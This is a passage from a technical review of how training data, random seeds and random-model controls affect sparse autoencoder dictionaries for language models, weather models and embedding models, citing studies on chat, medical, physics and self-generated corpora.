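The transfer study and the dataset study mostly do not conflict. The transfer study changed the model, kept the text the same and measured average reconstruction, while the dataset study changed the text and tested a direction that matters mainly on harmful requests. Such requests are rare in general text, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average without a latent for them.

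Feature drift also fits the dataset study. A base model can represent a concept that has no latent in a dictionary trained on web text. The two-by-two test suggests that the base model already had much of what refusal requires, and that chat data made this appear often enough for the SAE to learn it. Fine-tuning may therefore add few new concepts, even though an SAE needs chat data to find the relevant ones.

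It is less clear how many concepts fine-tuning adds. Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models using conversations. These SAEs left about 9% less of the variance unexplained than the base SAEs did, with only a quarter as much training data. The advantage could come from new concepts, or from existing ones that are more common in conversations. Training SAEs on the base models using conversations would help separate these explanations, but the study did not include that combination. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for the base and chat models together, so researchers can look for latents that matter in only one of them.

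In the transfer study, Kissane and colleagues thought that SAEs trained on base models could probably be used to interpret and steer chat models without further training. By the time of the dataset study, they thought it much less likely that an SAE could be trained once and reused for any task, and they recommended training on text from the relevant domain when an existing SAE fails.

Continuing to train an existing SAE is a way to follow that advice with less compute. On Gemma 2 9B, Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between this approach and training from scratch on conversations, and they recommend it as the default. McDougall and colleagues used the same approach for the Gemma 3 chat models. They took users' messages from LmSys and another public collection but had the Gemma models write the replies, so the SAEs learned from the kind of text each model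 produces. Kissane and colleagues had suggested replacing the replies in this way because those in LmSys come from many chatbots.

Reusing activations may also ease a shortage of domain text. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE with about 32,000 latents explained almost as much variance when trained on 40 million stored activations, each used 16 times, as when trained on 640 million distinct activations. Forty million were also enough for Python code, but mathematical text needed 80 million. They did not test conversations, and reusing data cannot supply features that are missing from it.

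Some researchers still train SAEs for chat models on web text. He et al. did so for Qwen3 and found latents that could make the models more likely to refuse. An SAE trained on web text can therefore learn useful refusal latents. They did not train a matching SAE on conversations, so we cannot tell from their results whether chat data would have given better latents.

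## Medical text and weather data: dictionaries trained on narrow corpora

Some researchers train dictionaries on text from a single field, such as medicine, which covers far fewer subjects than chat transcripts do. They do this so that concepts too rare to get latents in a general dictionary become common enough to get them.

Suppose that 1% of a general corpus concerns medicine and that a certain disease appears once in 100 million tokens. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including the disease. In a purely medical corpus, the disease would appear once in a million tokens, so about a million live latents would be enough. In a mixture that is 20% medical, it would appear once in 5 million tokens, while non-medical concepts would become only 19% less common. The rule comes from general text and a single model,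 so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a mixture seems to give much of the benefit of a purely medical corpus with little loss of coverage of other subjects.

### Training only on medical text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 residual stream activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (49 million tokens). The dictionaries had between 16,384 and about a million latents. The baseline was Gemma Scope, whose SAEs were trained on 80 to 330 times as many tokens of general text.

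On medical text, the new SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every sparsity level. They also preserved Gemma's predictions better. A dictionary trained on a narrow corpus can therefore outperform a general one on its subject with roughly 1% of the training data.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the medical content. About 94% of the questions come from one collection of medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues formatted every example as a question, options and answer, so their SAEs could learn this layout as well as the medicine. The two sets of SAEs also differed in training procedure, and the paper describes no held-out questions, so the test text may have overlapped with the training text. A general SAE trained with the same code on 49 million tokens would help separate these effects. In the better-controlled Qwen comparison, the gain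 was only 6 or 7 percentage points.

O'Neill and colleagues tested interpretability with the common automated method on up to 1,000 latents, using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions. They scored the predictions based on those descriptions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Their examples include latents for taste sensations (0.94), infectious mononucleosis (1.00) and the femur in injuries (1.00). The Gemma Scope examples from the same text include latents for the word "often" (0.98) and forms of "get" (0.99).

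These Gemma Scope latents are just as predictable, but they carry little medical information. Both lists are selections, so they don't show how common each kind of latent is. The paper also compares F1 scores across many latents, but the medical dictionary had about 65,000 latents and the Gemma Scope one about 32,000, so width could explain part of any difference in scores. The test also left out latents with fewer than 250 examples, and these rare latents are a main reason for training on a narrow corpus.

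O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict the SAEs' reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed directions that a better dictionary could have included. The errors of the medical SAEs were harder to predict, which suggests that they had missed fewer such directions.

However, the medical SAEs left more variance unexplained after the map's prediction was added to the reconstruction. For example, suppose a general SAE leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and the map recovers half of that, so 20% remains. A medical SAE might leave only 25% unexplained, but if the map recovers a tenth of that, 22.5% remains. The paper concludes that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, which is too strong a conclusion when a large error of unknown origin remains.

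The paper gives no count of dead latents, although the widest dictionary had only about 47 training tokens per latent, compared with 15,000 for the widest Gemma Scope dictionary. The target L0 rose with width to about 650, at which each latent would fire about 30,000 times on average, but many latents could still never fire.

### Oversampling one subject

Anthropic made a milder change in 2024, adding extra biology text to the training mix for some of its dictionaries, which it described in a note on its interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It wanted the latents to represent biology more accurately so that they could help detect harmful requests about biological weapons. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either latents or raw activations from the middle of the residual stream, and tested them on other datasets.

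Oversampling suits a dictionary that must serve many purposes, because the training data still includes general text. But a bioweapons classifier can only measure what the dictionary gained on biology, not what it lost elsewhere. The team also used an L1 penalty for classifiers trained on latents and an L2 penalty for those trained on raw activations, which complicates the comparison between them. To find the best amount of oversampling, researchers would need to train otherwise identical SAEs on different mixtures and test each one on both biology and unrelated concepts.

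### Fine-tuning a general SAE

Researchers can also start from a general SAE and continue training it on one subject. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with an SAE of 16,384 latents that had been trained on activations from Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2, as it processed general web text. They began with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched the web corpus for related passages until they had 13.9 million tokens.

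They compared several search methods. One matches words, and another, dense retrieval, compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent a passage's meaning. A further step reranks the results by how closely each passage's training gradient agrees with that of the physics papers, so the passages that would change the SAE in the same way as the papers rank highest.

The baseline was the same SAE fine-tuned on the full web corpus, so extra training alone could not explain an improvement. At the same L0, averaged over three seeds, the physics SAEs preserved Gemma's predictions on physics papers better than the baseline did. Dense retrieval worked better than word matching, and reranking improved the results slightly more. With dense retrieval, the latents also covered more of the rare words in physics papers.

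Muhamed and colleagues also trained repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens. This improved results on physics papers but worsened them on physics questions and instructions, probably because the SAE had learned the layout of the papers. The same problem could arise with O'Neill and colleagues' exam questions, and a test on medical text with a different layout would show how serious it is.

In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs for Pythia-70M on 8 million tokens, which they found using just five short biographies. They wanted to correct a classifier that told professors from nurses. Every professor in its training data was male and every nurse female, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst:

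| Method | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | – |
| General SAEs | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned SAEs | 88.5% | 89.5% |

The fine-tuned SAEs had a large advantage at first, but retraining the classifier removed nearly all of it. Unlike in the physics experiment, the general SAEs received no extra training, so part of the initial advantage may come from the 8 million additional tokens the fine-tuned SAEs were trained on. Both experiments tested performance only on the target subject, so they don't show how much of the general dictionary survived fine-tuning.

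Fine-tuning on physics did not make the latents easier to explain than the baseline's. Muhamed and colleagues then replaced the average loss with a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples in the batch and $t$ controls the tilt. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 3.7 with $t = 1$ and 4.9 with $t = 10$, close to the largest loss. Examples with rare concepts often have high losses, so the tilted loss puts more weight on learning those concepts.

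The tilted loss produced latents that covered more rare words and were easier to explain. It also made them fire more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues consider useful for detecting a rare concept but worse for controlling it precisely. At very high or very low L0, training could leave many latents inactive.

### Text that the model writes itself

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead restricted the training text to what the studied model itself generated. They suspected that text unlike the model's training data leads an SAE to learn latents that misrepresent the model, so they prompted each model with only its start-of-text token and trained a TopK SAE on 100 million tokens of its output, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B.

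They trained each SAE twice with different seeds and paired the latents of the two runs. The table shows the share of pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, for SAEs trained on the model's own text and on two collections of mostly web text:

| Studied model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
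| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Dictionaries trained on the models' own text were less consistent across seeds than those trained on web text in nine of the ten comparisons. The models' own text compared better with instruction datasets, which contain requests and model answers. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched across seeds with the model's own text, compared with 13–22% for three instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, two of those datasets did about as well as the model's own text, at 71%.

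Cho and colleagues attribute the lower figures for instruction data to its unfamiliarity, since these Pythia models had no instruction training. But instruction datasets may also be less varied than free text, and the experiment did not control for this. The comparison between the two Pythia models is stronger evidence for their explanation. Each model's SAEs were more consistent when trained on text that model had generated than on text generated by the other, although both models had learned from the same data.

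Cho and colleagues think web text did better because it is more varied. Most of the sets of text generated by the models contained over 95% of the vocabulary, but the texts in them began with a much smaller range of tokens. Only 10% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token for Llama 3.1 8B, and only 0.4% for Gemma.

SAEs trained on the models' own text did better on other measures. They gave the best results in 12 of 18 tests with simple text classifiers. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", defined as latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. Such latents are not necessarily fake, because they might track something real and very common. Cho and colleagues did not check whether individual latents were interpretable.

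Self-generated text could help where outside data are scarce, and Cho and colleagues suggest biology and robotics as examples. It is less promising for rare concepts, because a model that writes freely should mention a rare disease about as rarely as its training text did. A researcher would still have to steer it towards medicine.

### Weather data that run out

A narrow dataset may be too small to finish training an SAE. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts global weather. GraphCast covers the Earth with a mesh of 40,962 points and computes a vector of 512 numbers for each one. Running it on 40 years of weather records, at six-hour intervals, produced 2.39 billion activation vectors per layer.

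The reconstruction error levelled off only when training used at least 20 years of data, or about 1.2 billion vectors. This is a lot for dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents. One possible reason is that neighbouring points and successive six-hour intervals have similar weather, so each new vector adds little information.

MacMillan and Ouellette used AuxK to revive dead latents, counting a latent as dead if it had not fired for 5 million vectors. Their SAEs kept between 16 and 256 latents active per vector. Dead latents took much longer to revive in the sparser SAEs, especially those with wide dictionaries, and some of these SAEs never reached 90% live latents. Widening the dictionary did not measurably reduce the error in the sparser SAEs, perhaps because many of the additional latents stayed dead.

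MacMillan and Ouellette chose not to reuse data, so training ended when the 40 years of data ran out. They suggest that different AuxK settings might help. A second pass over the data might also have helped. Reusing activations worked for Koriagin and colleagues, but their result concerns explained variance in a language model and may not apply to dead latents in a weather model.

### Reusing a small medical corpus

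The SAEs for medical search in *Explanations that Transfer* went through their corpus 100 times. They work on embeddings of whole passages, so each passage provides a single training example instead of hundreds. The corpus has 244,600 passages, far fewer examples than the millions or billions of tokens in the other studies. The table shows the share of latents that never fired on the training data, with and without an auxiliary loss like AuxK:

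| Embedding model | Dictionary width | Active latents | Dead | Dead with auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 5.4% | – |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 1.2% | – |
| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 1.0% | – |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 29.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 4.1% | – |

The auxiliary loss revived nearly all the dead latents but did not improve search. The researchers measured search quality on a 100-point scale that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. The score stayed about the same on the training corpus. On five other medical collections, each tested with 64 and 128 active latents, three of the ten scores fell and the other seven did not clearly change. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1. A low number of dead latents therefore does not by itself show that a dictionary has become more useful.

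The revived latents may have learned details specific to the training corpus. With so few distinct passages, widening the dictionary had a similar effect. With BGE embeddings and 128 active latents, going from 3,072 to 21,504 latents lowered the search score from 59.4 to 57.7 on the training corpus and from 71.8 to 64.5 on MIRIAD, a separate collection of medical literature.

Training on one medical corpus did not always hurt performance on others. Most of these SAEs also learned to match questions with relevant passages, which complicates the comparison, so the figures here are for SAEs trained only for reconstruction. With 64 active latents, the Gemini version scored 7.0 points below the original embeddings on the training corpus and 8.7 to 13.2 points below on the other five. The BGE version lost 5.2 points on the training corpus and 2.9 to 7.9 on the others. The narrow corpus therefore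 seems to have caused an additional loss for Gemini, while most of BGE's loss probably came from compressing each embedding into 64 latents.

The latents' meanings also transferred only partly. In one BGE dictionary, descriptions written from the training corpus predicted where latents fired, with a correlation of 0.44 on that corpus and 0.23 to 0.33 on the others.

### Does a narrow corpus split concepts?

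A dictionary trained on one subject might use its spare latents to split common concepts into smaller parts instead of learning rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues' model allows for either outcome. Removing all non-medical text frees the latents that other subjects would have used, but it makes every medical concept more common by the same factor, so it doesn't change which medical concepts reduce the loss most. A freed latent could go to a rare disease or to a more specific diabetes concept, depending on which reduces the loss more.

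By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues expect broad training text to make splitting worse, but they did not measure splitting in either kind of dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that finer latents explain why ordinary fine-tuning on physics did not improve interpretability. They base this on an earlier finding that latents are harder to interpret in wider dictionaries.

In the weather study, the single latent that best detected tropical cyclones came from a dictionary of 4,096 latents and had an F1 score of 0.48. Detection was worse in wider dictionaries. MacMillan and Ouellette hypothesise that these had separate latents for storms in different regions, but they did not test whether several latents together could detect cyclones better. Dead latents could also be responsible, because they were harder to revive in wide dictionaries. Detection of atmospheric rivers, which are long bands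 of moist air, showed no clear trend with dictionary width.

None of these studies tested whether narrowing the corpus causes splitting. A direct test would train two SAEs of the same width on the same number of tokens, one from a narrow corpus and one from a general corpus, then count how many latents each needs to detect a set of labelled concepts. The closest evidence is the refusal test on Qwen, where the SAE trained on chat transcripts needed far fewer latents than the one trained on the Pile. But refusal is only one concept, and chat transcripts are much more varied than medical exam questions.

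## Two controls: a different random seed and an untrained model

Suppose an SAE trained on web text and one trained on chat transcripts share only 40% of their latents. The difference in text may not be the cause, because two SAEs trained on the same text can differ just as much if they start from different random weights. A dataset comparison therefore needs a control in which only the seed changes. It also needs a control that replaces the studied model with one whose weights are random. If an SAE finds similar latents in that model, those latents reflect the text and the model's architecture, and they reveal little about what the studied model learned in training.

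### How many latents two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents, giving each exactly one counterpart and maximizing the average cosine similarity across pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

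Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance. It is still a fairly loose match, because the two directions can be 45 degrees apart, and each then accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

When SAEs with about 32,000 latents were trained on 8 billion tokens from an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. With about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Most pairs of latents were either close matches or had little in common, so changing the similarity threshold doesn't affect the result much.

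The share of latents without a counterpart in any other run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Wider dictionaries and larger values of $k$ lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it. The overlap was similar across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Paulo and Belrose found the same dependence on the seed in other language models and on a second dataset.

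Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 at predicting where it fired. The latent paired with it in the second SAE fired on short fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

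The original Gemma Scope release, a widely used set of SAEs, hides this problem. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, so the shared starting weights may partly explain any matching latents that researchers find in neighbouring layers.

### What follows for the idea of true features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima, so different starting weights lead to different minima.

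Later work mostly disputes how general the result is. Earlier studies had found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents, but those studies used ReLU SAEs with narrower dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) note that Song, Muhamed and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025, with TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones in the settings they selected.

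In the public discussion of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggested that dead latents may explain part of this disagreement. This is plausible because a latent that dies at the start and never gets a gradient keeps its random starting direction, so it will not match anything in another run. If 40% of latents die this way in each SAE, at most 60% can be shared, however consistent the live ones are. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out such latents by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.1 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

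A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose on the comparison between ReLU and TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. If 76 of them did, the latent's reappearance rate was 80%. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They then compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

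| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable, but they reconstructed the activations worse at a similar L0. One ReLU SAE was more stable than a TopK SAE that explained about the same variance (85.6% for ReLU and 86.2% for TopK), but it used almost three times as many latents per token. The stability percentages from Gerasimov and colleagues are not comparable with the 30% for Llama, because their matching method ignored the encoder and let several latents match the same counterpart.

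### How stability depends on the amount of data

More training makes dictionaries more consistent, but the gains shrink. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tracked sparse autoencoders trained with three random seeds on Pythia-70M from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with $k = 64$ and 56% with $k = 128$, but only 3% with $k = 256$. Most latents with $k = 256$ fired rarely or never, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

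Lim and colleagues found that 15% of latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion, excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs and those that fired too rarely to measure. Many studies of narrow corpora stop training near 50 million tokens. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, trained their medical SAEs on 49 million, so a second seed might have given them a very different set of latents.

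All three seed studies kept the order of the training data fixed, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes the runs easier to match. Two SAEs trained on different samples of the same corpus might agree even less, and such a pair would be the fairer control for a comparison between corpora.

### Different latents, same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether an unstable latent's direction is missing from the other dictionaries, or whether the other SAEs cover the same region of activation space with a different set of directions. For example, one SAE could cover a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could cover it with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Either set can express every vector in the region. But the cosine similarity between directions from different sets is always 0.67 or −0.33, so no latent passes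 the 0.7 threshold.

Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace that fitted one SAE's unstable latents also fitted those of the others. In artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, SAEs found the plane but learned different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows one way instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

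Removing unstable latents also affected the model less than removing stable ones. Unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so the team removed four times as many of them. The effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions was still much smaller. Descriptions of unstable latents often concerned spelling, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

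This qualifies Paulo and Belrose's conclusion. A second seed changes many of the latents, but it changes the ones that contribute most much less. Even in this setting, only about half of the latents appeared in nearly every run, so the result still doesn't support the idea of a complete list of features.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict where a decoder direction can point. The method groups the activations into clusters and requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. One version also allows a small correction. Fel and colleagues reported much greater agreement between runs.

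Brzozowski and Chung argue that two runs of an archetypal SAE agree because they start from identical dictionaries. The clustering gives the same centres every time, and each decoder direction starts at one of them. When they gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance between the two dictionaries, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs, it fell to 0.17.

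They also started ordinary TopK SAEs from the cluster centres. The final distance between runs was 0.11, compared with 0.17 for archetypal SAEs and 0.20 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. The archetypal SAEs had by far the worst reconstructions of the three. The experiments covered only one layer of one language model and one class of photographs, and did not include a search for better settings, so the archetypal restriction may still help elsewhere.

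Centring the data also matters here. Before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation vector, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, because they all lay in roughly the same direction from zero. Subtracting it reduced the similarity to 0.002. Without this step, two dictionaries can look alike because the vectors in both point towards the average activation.

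Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a method of their own. In ordinary SAEs, they found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions were almost perpendicular. Aligned training forces the inner product of the two to equal one. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $a_i$ is a vector that training can change freely, the encoder direction is

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i.$$

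If $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a_i = (1, 0)$, their inner product is 0.6. The formula adds $0.4\,d_i$ to $a_i$, which gives $w_i = (1.24, 0.32)$, whose inner product with $d_i$ is 1. Tied initialization gives a latent a similar relationship at the start of training, but aligned training keeps it throughout.

In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, this reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, dictionaries from different seeds were also more alike throughout training. Reconstruction improved too, and this result and the one on dead latents held when the team increased the training data from 50 million to 500 million tokens. They tested only two language models.

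Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After about 2 million tokens of further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly better on automated interpretability and concept detection but slightly worse on two tests that remove a concept from the model. The drawback is having to train all the original SAEs.

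Lim and colleagues tried to avoid the need for multiple runs by predicting a latent's stability from one. Their best single predictor was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this measure ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, and a combination of six measures did so 87% of the time. How often a latent fires was much less useful, at 61%.

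They had expected the opposite, that every run would have to find the isolated latents. A crowded latent might pass the 0.7 threshold only because it resembles a neighbour of its true counterpart. But matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so most of the matches seem to be real.

### SAEs trained on random models

A dictionary could be perfectly stable and still describe only the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on versions of the Pythia models that had learned nothing. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and each SAE saw 100 million tokens of web text. The team compared five versions of each model:

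- the normal trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs.

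The team scored 100 latents per SAE for automated interpretability. The scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, especially at larger sizes, while the noise control scored near chance. The random models also differed more clearly from the noise control than from the trained model on reconstruction measures. A smaller set of runs on 1 billion tokens gave similar results.

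A random model can produce interpretable latents because it still responds consistently to its input. In the random models, the word "river" enters as the same vector each time. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum with the same sparse coefficients but different directions. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "river" even though the model has learned nothing about rivers. The noise control removes this consistency, which is probably why its latents were so hard to describe. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but did not settle which effect matters more.

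The random and trained dictionaries did differ in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it tended to stay low, because their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

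These results do not show what percentage of the dictionary comes from the text, because two dictionaries can have the same average score with entirely different latents. A latent that detects one word can score as high as one that detects a mistake in computer code. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score cannot show that SAEs find anything in a trained model beyond what comes from the text. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

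Training also appears to matter more in some settings. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts may be less sparse in the input than language concepts.

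Gerasimov and colleagues combined the two controls by training SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the agreement across seeds disappeared, although some latents still got high interpretability scores. Comparing seeds therefore reveals an effect of training that the usual scores miss. At least in GPT-2, the large set of latents that nearly every run finds depends on the model's training and not only on the text.

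### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens per SAE. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder directions did. A milder baseline let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table shows results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

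| Test | Fully trained | Decoder kept near start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

On automated interpretability, the mild baseline scored 0.88 and the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90. Freezing the decoder did not lower performance on the concept test, which is far from trivial, since random guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

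The mild baseline is better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. The fully frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction and editing, and they still learned half of their weights. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn to detect real concepts. Interpretability and concept tests mostly measure the encoder, because they depend on when a latent fires.

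These baselines also leave the language model intact, so they can't show whether a result comes from the text or from what the model learned. They show how little some benchmarks depend on a fully trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs. Their experiments may also help explain seed dependence. They observed that the loss levels off early, while the decoder directions are still near their random starting values. If training stops there, two seeds will give different dictionaries.

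### Which dataset comparisons used several seeds

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text in their chat comparison. Their reconstruction results are probably more reliable than those for individual latents. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, training with two different seeds gave similar results, even though the seed also changed which text samples the SAEs saw.

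Muhamed and colleagues averaged their physics results over three seeds, so the advantage they found in preserving Gemma's predictions is less likely to be an accident of one run. Cho and colleagues had only one pair of seeds per corpus, so it is hard to say how much the agreement between seeds would vary from pair to pair. Differences of one or two percentage points between the Pile and a model's own text could easily be noise. The larger gap for FLAN, a collection of instructions, is less likely to be noise. On Pythia 1.4B, 61% of latents matched across seeds for FLAN, compared with 71% for the model's own text.

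Cho and colleagues found that only 9–11% of latents on Llama 3.1 8B matched across seeds when the text was the same. They did not measure how much dictionaries from different corpora differ, but this result gives a baseline for that comparison, since about 90% of latents would go unmatched even if changing the corpus had no effect.

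## Attention outputs in Llama 3.1 8B: latents that point where the data hardly vary

In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on attention outputs have far more dead latents than otherwise identical SAEs trained on the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) links this to the fact that attention outputs vary mostly within a smaller part of activation space. A latent that starts in a random direction therefore responds to them only weakly.

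An attention block moves information between tokens. In this model it has 32 heads, and each head gathers information from earlier tokens and produces 128 numbers. The block joins these into a vector of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. This gives the attention output, which the block adds to the residual stream.

### Effective rank

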